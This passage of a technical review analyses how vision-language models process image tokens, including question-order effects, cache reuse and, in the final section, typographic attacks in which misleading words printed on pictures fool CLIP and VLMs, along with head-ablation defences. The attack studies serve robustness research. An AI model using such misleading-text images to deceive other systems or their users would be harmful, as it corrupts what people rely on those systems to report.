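Image tokens probably need so little further processing because they seem to enter the language model with much of their meaning already in place. *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compared image tokens with the vectors that a language model produces for words in sentences. Image tokens at the input and in the early layers were most similar to word vectors from the middle layers, roughly layers 8 to 16.

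Chowdhury, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision-Language Models*, replaced the updates to image tokens with fixed averages, so that every image token in a layer received the same update. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, this did little harm in many early and late layers, but accuracy fell sharply when the replacement reached the middle layers, roughly 14 to 21. If this also holds when the question comes first, the mark on the referent appears in layers where accuracy depends on the updates to image tokens, while much of the amplification appears in layers where it depends on them less.

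The timing of the answer also supports this. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, asked Qwen2-VL-7B, an older relative of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for the colour of a square next to another one. They then replaced the last token's vector with the one from a run with a different image and question. Doing this in layers 20 to 22 transferred the position of the correct square, and doing it from layer 23 onwards transferred the colour itself. The last token already contains the answer by layer 23, so amplifying the colour in the image tokens after that could only reinforce it.

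Cui and colleagues also found that most of the spatial information came from the vision encoder, which had spread it over the whole image, including the background. The language model added information about order to the objects' tokens, but this was secondary. These findings are compatible with a mark on the referent, since the mark would record the result of a spatial comparison, not the positions compared. But freezing the referent's 16 tokens leaves most of the spatial information untouched, so the freezing experiment can show little about how the model finds the right object.

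Text can also affect how a model interprets a picture while hardly involving the image tokens. *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* (2026) tested pictures that have two interpretations, using prompts that gave the first letter of one of them. Information from this hint moved from its own token to the last token, mainly in layers 15 to 20. Swapping the queries with which the text tokens attend to the image accounted for only about 3 per cent of the hint's effect. A first letter points to a word rather than a region of the picture, so this kind of hint can easily work through the text alone. To attribute an answer to recoding, researchers have to change the image tokens and leave the text as it is, as the steering experiments with the reference vector do.

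## What question order and text prefixes do to accuracy

Most models answer less accurately when the question comes before the image, even though text placed there can improve the image tokens. Because the model already has the question when it processes the image, the question can mark the object it refers to and, in later layers, strengthen that object's colour and shape in the image tokens.

### Describing a picture before showing it

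Liu and colleagues tested whether text improves the image tokens themselves by examining the value vectors that LLaVA-OneVision-7B's attention heads compute for those tokens, instead of asking the model for an answer. One test used photographs from RefCOCO, and the task was to outline the object that a phrase describes. They ran the phrase through the model without the image and selected the image patches whose value vectors had the largest dot products with the phrase's last vector. The score is the overlap between the selected region and the true one, as a percentage of the total area the two cover. Each score comes from the best head in the model.

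They outlined things in driving scenes from BDD-10K in much the same way. In a third test, on SPair-71K, they matched points between two pictures of the same kind of object, such as the front wheels of two bicycles. They then put text before the image, using a caption for RefCOCO, the object's name for SPair-71K, and a sentence giving the time of day and road type for BDD-10K.

| Text before the image | RefCOCO | SPair-71K | City street by day | Highway at night |
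|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8 | 46.1 | 69.7 | 63.4 |
| True description | 65.3 | 46.5 | 70.4 | 68.2 |
| Unrelated sentence | 64.4 | 45.8 | 68.9 | 63.2 |
| False description | – | 44.9 | 68.5 | 62.1 |

Only the gain for highways at night is large, at 4.8 points, possibly because a description adds more when the scene is dark. The unrelated sentence, about croissants and tea on a wooden table, lowered every score slightly, so the gains depend on the content of the text. A false description that called the night highway a city street by day did more harm, lowering the score to 62.1.

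The helpful texts all stated something true about the picture, whereas a question mostly indicates what the user wants to know. Better image tokens also don't necessarily improve answers, since models often fail to use correct visual information.

### The cost of asking first

Abhinandan and colleagues gave five models the same system prompt, image and question, and changed only whether the question came before or after the image. Their main test, NaturalBench, has 1,900 groups, each with two images and two questions. A group counts as correct only if the model answers both questions correctly for both images. Qwen3-VL-8B got 27.0 per cent of the groups right when the question came first and 35.1 per cent when the image came first.

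This strict score magnifies the difference. The model got 75.3 per cent of single answers right with the question first and 79.2 per cent with the image first, a gap of 3.9 points. If the four answers in a group were independent, the group scores would be 0.753⁴, or 32.1 per cent, and 0.792⁴, or 39.3 per cent, a gap of 7.2 points.

The table also gives the gaps on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is in the picture, and on Winoground, which tests whether it can match images to captions that contain the same words in a different order. A positive gap means the model does worse when the question comes first.

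| Model | NaturalBench, question-first | NaturalBench, image-first | Gap | POPE gap | Winoground gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.0% | 35.1% | 8.1 | 2.1 | 9.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10.2% | 27.7% | 17.5 | 5.7 | 18.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | 27.6% | 35.5% | 7.9 | 5.3 | 21.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.0% | 12.3% | 12.3 | 37.1 | 4.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 23.2% | 22.6% | −0.6 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

With the question first, LLaVA-1.5-7B says "yes" to nearly everything. Gemma-3-27B is the only model without an accuracy gap between the two orders. It is also the largest of the five and the only one whose image tokens attend to one another in both directions, so the comparison doesn't show which of these prevents the gap.

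In *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models*, Gupta and Gandelsman (2026) independently found the same problem using multiple-choice questions. MMStar's questions require the image, RealWorldQA's are about everyday scenes, and AI2D's are about science diagrams. In each cell of the next table, the first number is accuracy when the image comes before the question and its options, and the second is accuracy when the image comes after them.

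| Model | MMStar | RealWorldQA | AI2D |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 61.6 → 35.5 | 61.8 → 38.2 | 83.6 → 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.1 → 45.3 | 67.8 → 60.0 | 84.5 → 69.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.9 → 44.9 | 71.6 → 65.5 | 88.0 → 78.5 |

Accuracy differs by 6 to 26 points between the two orders. InternVL2-8B scored 29.2 per cent on MMStar without any image, where guessing gives 25. Adding the image raised that score by 32.4 points when it came before the question, but by only 6.3 when it came after.

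The loss of accuracy seems to depend on having a specific question. When Gupta and Gandelsman asked InternVL2-8B for one-sentence captions of 500 photographs, 6.8 per cent of the captions named an object that wasn't there when the image came first and 7.2 per cent did when the text came first, a difference of two captions. The model doesn't have to match a request for a caption with any particular part of the picture.

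Written reasoning also narrows the accuracy gap. On MMStar, the gap was 19.0 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and 7.2 for a version that writes out its reasoning before it answers. On RealWorldQA, it shrank only from 6.1 to 5.0. The written reasoning comes after both the image and the question, so it gives the model another chance to combine them.

### Can the answer still read the question?

Abhinandan and colleagues argue that putting the question before the image improves how the model processes the image, but that the benefit is lost later. They say this is because the position where the model writes its answer receives little information from a question separated from it by hundreds of image tokens.

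Part of the evidence for better processing comes from the logit lens. In one example, the question asks whether an adult is chasing a child. With the image first, the patches decode to general words such as "boy" and "running". With the question first, some of the same patches decode to "adult", "chase", "child" and "ahead", yet the model answers wrongly. The example shows that the question influences the image tokens, but the patches may have copied "adult" and "child" from the question whether or not they fit the picture. To distinguish copying from better perception, one could ask about something absent from the image and check whether the patches still decode to its name.

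The change in the vectors is also hard to interpret as better perception. A system prompt before the image already lowers the mean cosine similarity with the image-only tokens to 0.91, and adding the question lowers it only to 0.86. These values correspond to angles of about 24 and 31 degrees, so an instruction unrelated to the picture causes much of the shift. In the living-room photograph with the television and the cat, the changes the two questions made to the image tokens were 92 to 96 per cent the same. Only about 5 per cent of each change was specific to the question, and that part was spread over the whole image.

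This result may still be compatible with a mark on the referent, because the mark can lie along a specific direction that accounts for little of the total change. Linear probes and averages over many images can detect such a direction, but it is easy to miss when measuring total change in one photograph. Abhinandan and colleagues suggest that the image features Qwen3-VL receives at several depths could also blur the effect.

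The first evidence about reading the question comes from attention weights, in an analysis that followed the answer position through the layers on 150 yes/no examples from NaturalBench.

| Measure at the answer position | Question-first | Image-first |
|---|---|---|
| Highest attention to the question | 0.068 | 0.148 |
| Highest attention to the image | 0.237 | 0.094 |
| Final probability of the correct answer | 0.14 | 0.85 |
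| Early commitment to a wrong answer | 41% | 2% |

They chose these 150 examples because the model had answered them correctly in image-first order and wrongly in question-first order. The last two rows therefore had to favour image-first order. The selection doesn't guarantee the difference in attention in the same way, but the size of that difference may not be typical as a result.

The knockout experiment avoids this selection by using 250 yes/no examples regardless of the answers. In all 36 layers, Abhinandan and colleagues blocked the answer position's attention to the question, the image or a random stretch of text. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

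| Blocked link from the answer position | Question-first | Image-first |
|---|---|---|
| To the question | +0.4 | −5.6 |
| To the image | −9.6 | 0.0 |
| To random text | +0.4 | −0.8 |

The answer position evidently relies on the tokens of whichever comes last, the question or the image. The paper takes this as confirmation that the model fails to read a question that comes first, but information about the question can also reach the answer position indirectly. When the image comes first, the question's tokens take in image content and pass it on, which is why blocking the answer position from the image tokens does no harm. When the question comes first, the image tokens can pass on the question's content in the same way, so blocking them removes the picture and perhaps much of the question too.

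When the question comes first, Qwen3-VL-8B gets 75.3 per cent of individual NaturalBench answers right. It could hardly do that without the question, so some of the question's information must reach the answer. The experiment is therefore just as consistent with that information passing through the recoded image tokens and losing detail on the way.

The knockout examples also contain very little of the gap they are meant to explain. Without blocking, accuracy was 57.6 per cent with the question first and 58.8 per cent with the image first, a difference of three answers in 250. Blocking the question in image-first order made a difference of 14 answers, and blocking the image in question-first order made a difference of 24.

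### Repeating the question or the image

If the question has to come before the image to guide perception and after it to be read, one remedy is to put it in both places. Abhinandan and colleagues tried this, and also repeating the image along with the question. The table gives the percentage of NaturalBench groups that each model got right.

| Model | Question, image | Image, question | Question, image, question | Image, question, image, question |
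|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.0 | 35.1 | 35.0 | 37.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10.2 | 27.7 | 19.1 | 27.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | 27.6 | 35.5 | 36.5 | 39.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.0 | 12.3 | 12.0 | – |
| Gemma-3-27B | 23.2 | 22.6 | 25.3 | 25.5 |

Repeating the question closes all or nearly all of the gap in three of the four models that have one, and about half of it in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It adds about 27 tokens to a prompt of 2,370, so it needs almost no extra memory or computation. Repeating the image as well nearly doubles the prompt's memory use and roughly quadruples the computation for attention.

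Comparing "image, question" with "question, image, question" is the most direct test of whether recoding helps. Both prompts put the question right before the answer, but only the second also puts it before the image, where it can change the image tokens. On NaturalBench, adding the question before the image made no difference to Qwen3-VL-8B's score, raised Gemma-3-27B's by 2.7 points and lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's by 8.6 points. On Winoground, it raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 31.8 to 37.5 per cent and Gemma-3-27B's from 20.8 to 25.3. On 2,000 open-ended questions from VQAv2, it lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 83.4 to 82.1.

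So recoded image tokens may help with images and captions that are easy to confuse, but they don't help in general. The Winoground gain may instead come from repeating the question, because the second copy can attend to the first. A prompt with both copies after the image would show how much repetition helps by itself.

Repeating the image should help a causal model for a different reason. Each token in the second copy can attend to the whole first copy, so it can use information from the entire image. Reversing or shuffling the patches of the second copy made little difference, which fits this explanation. But Gemma-3-27B's image tokens already attend to one another in both directions, and repeating the image still raised its Winoground score from 25.3 to 31.8 per cent, so access to the entire image can't be the only benefit.

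The control prompts suggest that something other than the question's distance from the answer causes the question-first gap. All scores below are for Qwen3-VL-8B on NaturalBench.

| Prompt | Groups right |
|---|---|
| Question, image | 27.0% |
| Question, image, image | 28.1% |
| Question, image, short cue | 29.2% |
| Question, image, question, image | 35.4% |
| Question, image, question, image, question | 35.2% |
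| Image, question, image, question | 37.4% |

In the fourth prompt, an image of about 2,300 tokens separates the last question from the answer, yet the model does as well as in image-first order. Repeating the question at the end brings no improvement. Accuracy seems to depend on the question appearing somewhere after an image, whether or not it is close to the answer. Its tokens can then attend to the parts of the image the question is about, which they can't do in ordinary question-first order.

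Some separate evidence supports the distance explanation. Abhinandan and colleagues predicted that the gap would grow with the number of image tokens, and it rose from 5 points at 64 tokens to 8 points at 324 before levelling off. But larger images also contain more detail that the model can match against the question, so this result fits either explanation.

Another possible reason the model handles question-first prompts badly is that models mostly learn from prompts with the image first. The best prompt in the table repeats that order, and it scores two points higher than the prompt with the same two images and two questions in the opposite order.

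### What patching and retraining reveal

Gupta and Gandelsman looked for the layers where the problem arises. They ran each example in both orders and copied the last token's vector from the image-first run into the question-first run, one layer at a time. Then they counted how many wrong answers this corrected among the examples that the model got right only in image-first order (487 for MMStar, 250 for RealWorldQA and 700 for AI2D).

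In InternVL2-8B, copying the vector before layer 17 corrected few answers. The share of answers corrected rose sharply around layers 18 to 20 and then stayed high. Qwen3-VL-8B showed a similar pattern on MMStar. The paper concludes that the failure is concentrated in a narrow band of middle layers.

The narrow band of layers where the rise occurs shows when the last token of the image-first run has collected the information needed for the answer. Some rise was inevitable, whatever went wrong in the question-first run. Copying that token's vector changes little in early layers, where the vector holds little about the answer, but would correct every one of these answers in the last layer, because the model computes its output from it. The question's tokens or the image tokens may therefore have gone wrong much earlier than the band.

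The second part of their study is a repair that they call test-time training. It adjusts the model's weights separately for each test example, without using the correct answer:

1. Run the example in both orders and record the probabilities of the possible answers.
2. Change some of the weights slightly so that the question-first probabilities move towards the image-first ones.
3. Repeat this three to five times, computing the image-first probabilities afresh each time.
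4. Record the answer and restore the original weights.

The quantity that each step reduces is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

loss = sum over answers a of p_image-first(a) × log [p_image-first(a) / p_question-first(a)]

Suppose there are two possible answers. If the image-first run gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the question-first run gives 0.4 and 0.6, the loss is 0.8 × log 2 + 0.2 × log(1/3), or about 0.33. If training moves the question-first probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, the loss falls to about 0.03. The image-first probabilities are a fixed target within each step, so the gradient changes the weights only through the question-first run.

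The method raised InternVL2-8B's question-first accuracy on MMStar from 35.5 to 61.5 per cent, almost exactly its original image-first accuracy. It closed about 80 per cent or more of the gap between the two orders in eight of the nine model-test combinations, and about half in the ninth, Qwen2.5-VL-7B on RealWorldQA. Image-first accuracy stayed the same or rose by up to 1.2 points.

We can learn less about the cause from this repair than its size suggests, because the training target is the image-first answer to the same question. A model that learns to copy this answer will do well even if it still handles question-first prompts badly. Copying isn't automatic in so few steps, since accuracy on MMStar reached only 43.9 per cent when the target stayed fixed throughout. But the method needs the image-first run anyway, so one could simply use the answer from that run.

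Gupta and Gandelsman also varied which layers they trained, to see whether the middle ones mattered most. For InternVL2-8B on MMStar, they trained five layers at a time.

| Layers trained | Gain in question-first accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5–9 | 25.2 points |
| 8–12 | 25.4 points |
| 13–17 | 25.5 points |
| 16–20 | 26.2 points |
| 18–22 | 26.0 points |
| 20–24 | 25.2 points |

Training the middle layers improved accuracy the most, but only by one point. On AI2D, training layers 18 to 22 raised accuracy from 64.5 to 83.0 per cent, while training layers 0 to 4 raised it to 82.0. Small changes almost anywhere in the network can correct the output, so this comparison is weak evidence about which layers cause the errors.

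The two explanations are compatible, because the middle layers, where the last token begins to go wrong in one explanation, are where it would collect the information from the question that is lacking in the other. Neither establishes why that information is missing or incomplete. The prompts with repeated questions suggest that the question tokens need to be able to attend to the image, and the speed of test-time training is consistent with a learned tendency that training could change. A causal mask alone doesn't make question-first prompts fail, since Llama-70B, the language model tested on picking items from lists of words, was about 99 per cent accurate in both orders.

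### Reusing image tokens computed under other text

Caching offers another way to measure how much image tokens depend on text. Servers can reuse an image's stored keys and values, but these are out of date if the text before the image has changed. The drop in accuracy from reusing them anyway indicates how much accuracy depends on image tokens computed with the new text.

In *VLCACHE*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) stored each image's keys and values under one prompt, then asked the benchmark's question under a different prompt. They varied the share of image tokens that the model recomputed. The table shows the average accuracy over 11 or 12 benchmarks.

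| Model | All tokens reused | 3.5–5% recomputed | All recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.0% | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 79.0% | 79.4% | 79.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.3% | 64.6% | 65.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 68.5% | 69.0% | 69.3% |

Reusing all of an image's stored tokens lowers average accuracy by about one percentage point at most, but the losses on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, are larger. Full reuse lowered Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy there from 86.9 to 83.0 per cent, and recomputing 30 per cent of the tokens raised it only to 84.3. The results also depend on how much text comes before the image. A question after the image can't make the image's stored tokens out of date, so small losses in such prompts are weak evidence of how a question before the image would affect accuracy.

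Qin and colleagues recompute the first tokens of each image, because errors in these tokens affect all the later ones that attend to them. Early image tokens should also depend more on the preceding text than later ones do. If all attention scores were equal and 20 text tokens came before the image, the first image token would give 20/21, or 95 per cent, of its attention to the text, while the thousandth would give it only 20/1,020, or 2 per cent. Real attention scores are far from equal, but later image tokens still have many more patches to attend to besides the text.

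Losses are much larger on tests that use documents or ask about named people, places or things. *CONDUIT* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) stored images from one request and reused them in a second, after different text. On five such datasets, full reuse lowered the average score by 8.1 points across three models. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the loss ranged from 2 points on MMLongBench-Doc, a set of long documents, to 22 on InfoSeek, which asks for facts about what a photograph shows.

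They then recomputed 10 per cent of the image tokens and compared ways of choosing them. Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 60.5 with all image tokens recomputed and 51.0 with all of them reused. Recomputing the first tokens of each image raised the average to 55.3. Their own method raised it to 58.7 by choosing tokens that receive much attention from the new question and also have long value vectors, which helps to avoid attention sinks. Across the three models, this method recovered 97.0 to 99.5 per cent of the score achieved by recomputing everything. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from updating a small number of tokens, which depend partly on the question.

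The 8.1-point loss reflects more than the text's influence, because many of these prompts contain several images, and an image's tokens also depend on the images before it. On four single-image benchmarks, where Chen and colleagues stored the image under a general instruction, full reuse lowered scores by at most 0.9 points on average and slightly raised one model's score. When one image comes with a question about what it shows, neutral image tokens are evidently almost as good as freshly computed ones.

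Stored tokens can also fail because they encode their old position in the prompt. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Visual KV Cache Reuse for Efficient Multi-Turn Iterative Multimodal Reasoning*, distinguished this problem from the missing influence of text. They worked with Mini-o3, a model that repeatedly crops an image and reasons about what to inspect next. Their system reuses stored tokens for large crops and processes small ones afresh. When they reused stored tokens without correcting the positions, the model could get stuck repeating the same words.

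With the positions corrected, the reasoning that led to the crop still had no influence on the tokens. To compensate, when this reasoning had attended to a patch, Wang and colleagues lengthened the patch's value vector by up to 15 per cent. They tested the system on three sets of questions about small details in images.

| Treatment of crops | VisualProbe | V* Bench | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
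| No crop images | 29.9% | 80.1% | 62.6% |
| Reuse with corrected positions | 50.4% | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Reuse with corrected positions and adjusted values | 54.8% | 87.4% | 73.1% |
| All crops processed afresh | 54.6% | 86.8% | 71.8% |

The adjustment added between 1.2 and 4.4 points, but it may help simply by directing the model's attention to the right patches, and reprocessing with the new text would not necessarily do the same. The second and last rows differ by 4.2, 3.2 and 0 points, which is a better guide to what the stored tokens lack. These differences may still overstate the role of text, because reprocessing also enlarges the crop and gives the model more visual detail.

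Gao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Cache Reuse for Efficient Multimodal Inference*, reuse tokens from images that are similar but not identical, such as two versions of a screenshot. Because the image can change as well as the text, their results can't isolate the effect of the text.

None of these systems has been tested with stored tokens in question-first order, where the image tokens may be an important route by which the question affects the answer. Replacing the image tokens with neutral ones, as Sen Sharma and colleagues did for words in a list, would test this. If accuracy rose, recoding would be part of the reason question-first prompts do worse.

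## Written words inside the image

The vision encoder converts words in a picture into image tokens along with the rest of the scene, so the same vectors have to represent both what the scene shows and what is written in it. Typographic attacks add a misleading word to a picture to test how well the encoder distinguishes the two.

Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI described the weakness in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). They studied CLIP, an OpenAI model with one network for images and one for text, trained together so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing its vector with those of captions such as "a photo of an apple" and picking the closest. When the researchers put a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. CLIP does not write text, so this report does not count it as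 a VLM, but many VLMs use its image network or a similar one as their vision encoder.

### Object and word in one vector

CLIP's image network has a single class token in addition to the patches. This token collects information from the patches through attention, and its final vector represents the whole picture. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) examined the class token in five open versions of CLIP, from the small ViT-B to the very large ViT-bigG. They used ImageNet-100, a set of photographs of 100 kinds of animals and objects, and printed the name of a wrong class at a random place on each photograph. Each picture then had two labels, one for the object and one for the word.

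At each layer, they trained one linear probe to predict the object from the class token and another to predict the word. The object probe improved gradually. The word probe did poorly in the first half of the network, then improved abruptly in the second half, and was more than 99 per cent accurate at the last layer of every model. Attention steps raised the accuracy of both probes, while feed-forward steps tended to lower it. This makes sense if the word starts in the patches where it is printed, because only attention can carry it from there to the class token.

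The final vector identifies the written word almost perfectly, but it still contains information about the object. Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* by changing only the captions. Given a choice between "an image of a cat" and "an image of a dog", CLIP often chose the caption that matched the written word. They then added captions that mention both the object and the written word, such as one for a cat with the word "dog" written on it. On 500 pictures, this improved classification by 30 per cent for a smaller CLIP model and 58 per cent for a larger one. The image vectors were the same in both tests, so they must already have contained the information about the object. This would be awkward as a defence, because whoever writes the captions has to know the misleading word.

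Cheng and colleagues also made heat maps showing which regions of an image raise its similarity to a caption. When the caption changed from "dog" to "cat", the bright area moved from the printed word to the cat's face. The map changed because it measured similarity to a different caption. CLIP's image network never receives the caption, so it processes the image the same way in both cases. The maps therefore don't support Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that text guides the vision encoder's attention.

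### Switching off the heads that read

To find the attention heads that carry the word to the class token, Hufe and colleagues added text to the bottom two rows of patches in 10,000 photographs that contained little text of their own. They gave each head a typographic attention score:

T = sum over images of [attention to text patches / attention to all patches]

Both amounts measure the class token's attention to patches, excluding its attention to itself. If the class token gives 0.60 of its attention to itself, 0.30 to patches with text and 0.10 to the other patches, that image adds 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75, to the score. If text covers 2 of the grid's 14 rows, a head that attends to all patches equally would get 2/14, or 0.14.

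In ViT-B, a few heads scored at least two standard deviations above the mean, all of them in the second half of the network. The word probe's accuracy began to rise quickly only after these heads. But the text was always in the same place, so a head that attends to the bottom of every picture would also score highly. The next stage guards against this by checking what each head does to accuracy:

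1. Rank all heads by their score and start with the highest.
2. Set the head's contribution to the class token to zero, leaving its contributions to the patches as they are.
3. If accuracy on pictures with added words does not improve, switch the head back on and try the next one. Stop after ten such failures in a row.
4. If accuracy on the original pictures is now at least one percentage point below that of the intact model, reject the head and stop. Otherwise keep it switched off and continue.

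The procedure needs labelled pictures but no training. The table shows percentage accuracy on ImageNet-100 with and without added words. In the "text blurred" column, ordinary text-detection software found and blurred the words before the images went to the intact model.

| Model | Share of heads switched off | Added words, intact | Added words, heads off | Added words, text blurred | Original pictures, intact | Original pictures, heads off |
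|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 5.6 | 46.9 | 66.8 | 68.5 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| ViT-L | 10.1 | 51.9 | 72.2 | 75.1 | 79.8 | 79.5 |
| ViT-H | 6.2 | 54.1 | 75.3 | 80.0 | 83.7 | 83.4 |
| ViT-G | 6.0 | 46.7 | 68.8 | 79.6 | 83.2 | 82.6 |
| ViT-bigG | 4.5 | 61.9 | 78.6 | 80.8 | 85.1 | 84.7 |

Switching off at most 10.1 per cent of the attention heads raised accuracy on pictures with added words by up to 22.06 points, and no model lost a full point on the original pictures. The heads were chosen using pictures of the same kind, so a test on photographs of objects with handwritten sticky notes is stronger evidence. Accuracy on those photographs rose by 9 to 31 points. Outside ImageNet, the largest loss on pictures without added words was 1.74 points, for ViT-L when classifying types of aircraft.

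In all five models, blurring the text worked better than switching off the heads, so the experiment is mainly useful for locating reading in a small part of the network. Useful reading also depends on these heads. When ViT-L had to pick the word in a picture from a short list, switching them off lowered its accuracy from 65.8 to 35.5 per cent.

Hufe and colleagues found that in the highest-scoring head in ViT-B, the class token attends more to the image patches when a picture contains text and more to itself when it does not. Attending to itself has little effect, much like the attention sinks in language models. Some ordinary ImageNet photographs also produced high attention to the patches, and many of these contained watermarks or copyright tags. Given a random picture with added words and a random one without, the amount of attention to the patches alone ranks them correctly 89 per cent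 of the time.

To test whether this attention causes the errors, they set it by hand in all the selected heads:

new attention = [α, (1 − α) × A / |A|]

α is the share that the class token gives to itself, A is the list of its weights on the patches, and |A| is their sum. With α = 0.2, the weights 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 from the example above become 0.20, 0.60 and 0.20. The patches keep their proportions, but the head now takes twice as much from them. Raising α made the added words less effective and lowering it made them more effective, so the errors do depend on how much these heads take from the patches.

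The weakness also affects specialised models. WhyLesionCLIP, a version of CLIP for photographs of skin lesions, correctly classified 84.1 per cent of the pictures in a melanoma test. Misleading labels on the pictures lowered this to 62.1 per cent, and switching off some attention heads brought it back up to 81.4 per cent.

### Scoring what a head passes on

Like other measures based only on attention weights, the typographic attention score ignores the value vectors. Two 2026 papers from the University of Virginia, both by Liu, Ye and colleagues, include them: *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (July) and *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (November). The November paper is a separate work with a different method, but the two papers share all six authors, a scoring formula and most of their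 tests, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Both papers choose a direction u in the space of a head's value vectors and ask which patches push the head's output that way:

attribution of patch j = a_j × (v_j · u − F), where F = sum over all tokens k of a_k × (v_k · u)

a_j is the class token's attention to patch j, v_j is the patch's value vector, and F is how far the head's whole output points along u. A patch gets a positive attribution if it points further along u than the output does. For example, if a patch has a weight of 0.3 and a projection of 2, and F is 0.8, its attribution is 0.3 × 1.2, or 0.36. The text score then compares M_text, the mean positive attribution of patches with text, with M_rest, the same mean for the other patches:

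text score = M_text / (M_text + M_rest)

In July, Liu and colleagues drew the directions at random, expecting some to match the concept of written text by chance. The score may work for a simpler reason that involves no concept. Averaged over many random directions, a patch's positive attribution is proportional to a_j × |v_j − o|, where a_j is the patch's attention weight, v_j is what the patch contributes, and o is the head's output. This relation is only approximate, because the method computes the ratio for each direction before averaging, but it would explain why new random directions hardly changed the results.

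In November, they instead learned the directions by training a sparse dictionary for each head, a small network that rewrites the head's output as a combination of a few features from a long list. This allowed a second score that needs no added text. For each feature, they collected the photographs that activate it most and used CLIP to measure how similar those photographs are to one another, which is the feature's "clarity". A feature for Siamese cats activates on similar pictures, while a feature for text activates on book covers, watermarks and shop signs, which have little else in common. Heads whose features have low clarity are therefore likely to be reading heads.

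Both papers then set α to 1 in the selected heads, so that the class token receives no information from the patches through those heads. The table shows average accuracy over five CLIP models. RTA-100 contains 1,000 pictures with misleading words. For the "edited pictures", an image generator added words in forms such as neon signs and billboards. Defense-Prefix, a 2023 method by Azuma and Matsui, trains an extra token for the captions.

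| Method | Original pictures | RTA-100 | Edited pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.5% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 70.1% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 71.4% |
| Text score, random directions | 81.0% | 71.7% | 77.0% |
| Text score, learned directions | 81.1% | 70.8% | 76.7% |
| Clarity | 80.5% | 69.9% | 75.3% |

Part of the advantage over Dyslexify may come from the data, because Hufe and colleagues reported 68.5 per cent on RTA-100 when their method could use a larger set of pictures. The largest gain was 46.9 points, for ViT-H on photographs with sticky notes when heads were selected by clarity. Selecting heads this way lowered ViT-bigG's score on the original pictures by 3.3 points. Switching a head off only when its output was unusually large for a picture without text reduced this loss to 0.4 points.

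The random directions did at least as well as the learned ones. In the November paper, Liu and colleagues also ranked heads by attribution, without a dictionary. This ranking predicted the effect of switching off each head slightly better than the dictionary-based text score did (rank correlations of 0.65 against 0.57 in ViT-B and 0.40 against 0.35 in ViT-H). The dictionaries mainly help when there are no pictures with added text to learn from.

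The November paper also has the better controls. For each model, Liu and colleagues switched off 20 random sets of late heads, each the same size as the set they had selected by clarity. Switching off the random sets changed accuracy on the edited pictures by −5.1 to +7.9 points on average, depending on the model, and lowered accuracy on the original pictures by 3.9 to 11.6 points. Switching off the heads selected by clarity raised accuracy on the edited pictures by 12.8 to 23.3 points. This gain was larger than the best random set's in every model, though by only 0.2 points in ViT-bigG.

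Another control replaced the added words with scrambled letter shapes. The text score still ranked the heads in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.98 in ViT-B and 0.79 in ViT-H. These heads seem to respond to the look of writing, whether or not it forms a word. In ViT-B, a blank border in place of the text predicted which heads mattered about as well as real words did, so some of that model's "reading" heads may just attend to the edges of pictures. The same is possible in Dyslexify, because its text is always in the same position.

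### Small gains in complete VLMs

Most VLMs do not use the class token, so changing only that token would not protect them. For VLMs, Liu and colleagues set the selected heads' output to zero at every patch in the vision encoder. They tested this on RIO-Bench, whose pictures contain a misleading word that the model has to ignore. The results below are from the November paper.

| Model | No added word | Easy attacks, intact | Easy attacks, heads off | Hard attacks, intact | Hard attacks, heads off |
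|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 94.6% | 49.9% | 52.3% | 46.1% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 94.9% | 74.1% | 75.8% | 64.5% | 66.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3% | 63.6% | 63.7% | 50.3% | 50.2% |

A misleading word in the image still makes recent VLMs much less accurate, and the defence recovers little of the loss. Gemma-3-12B lost about 45 points of accuracy on the easy attacks and regained 2.4 with the defence. The July paper found similarly small effects in seven VLMs, with average gains ranging from 0.01 points for InternVL3.5-14B to 1.73 for Gemma-3-4B, although Liu and colleagues describe the improvement as substantial. In CLIP's ViT-L, by contrast, Dyslexify recovered 20 of the 28 points lost.

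Even these small gains may not come from switching off reading heads. In a separate run on Gemma-3-12B, switching off the selected heads raised accuracy on the easy attacks from 50.7 to 51.7 per cent, while switching off an equally large random set from the same layers raised it to 51.8. The two sets also did about equally well on the medium attacks, and the selected heads did better only on the hard attacks, with 46.9 per cent against 46.0. The comparison used only one random set, so it is weak evidence either way, and the November paper does not claim that its selection beats random heads in VLMs.

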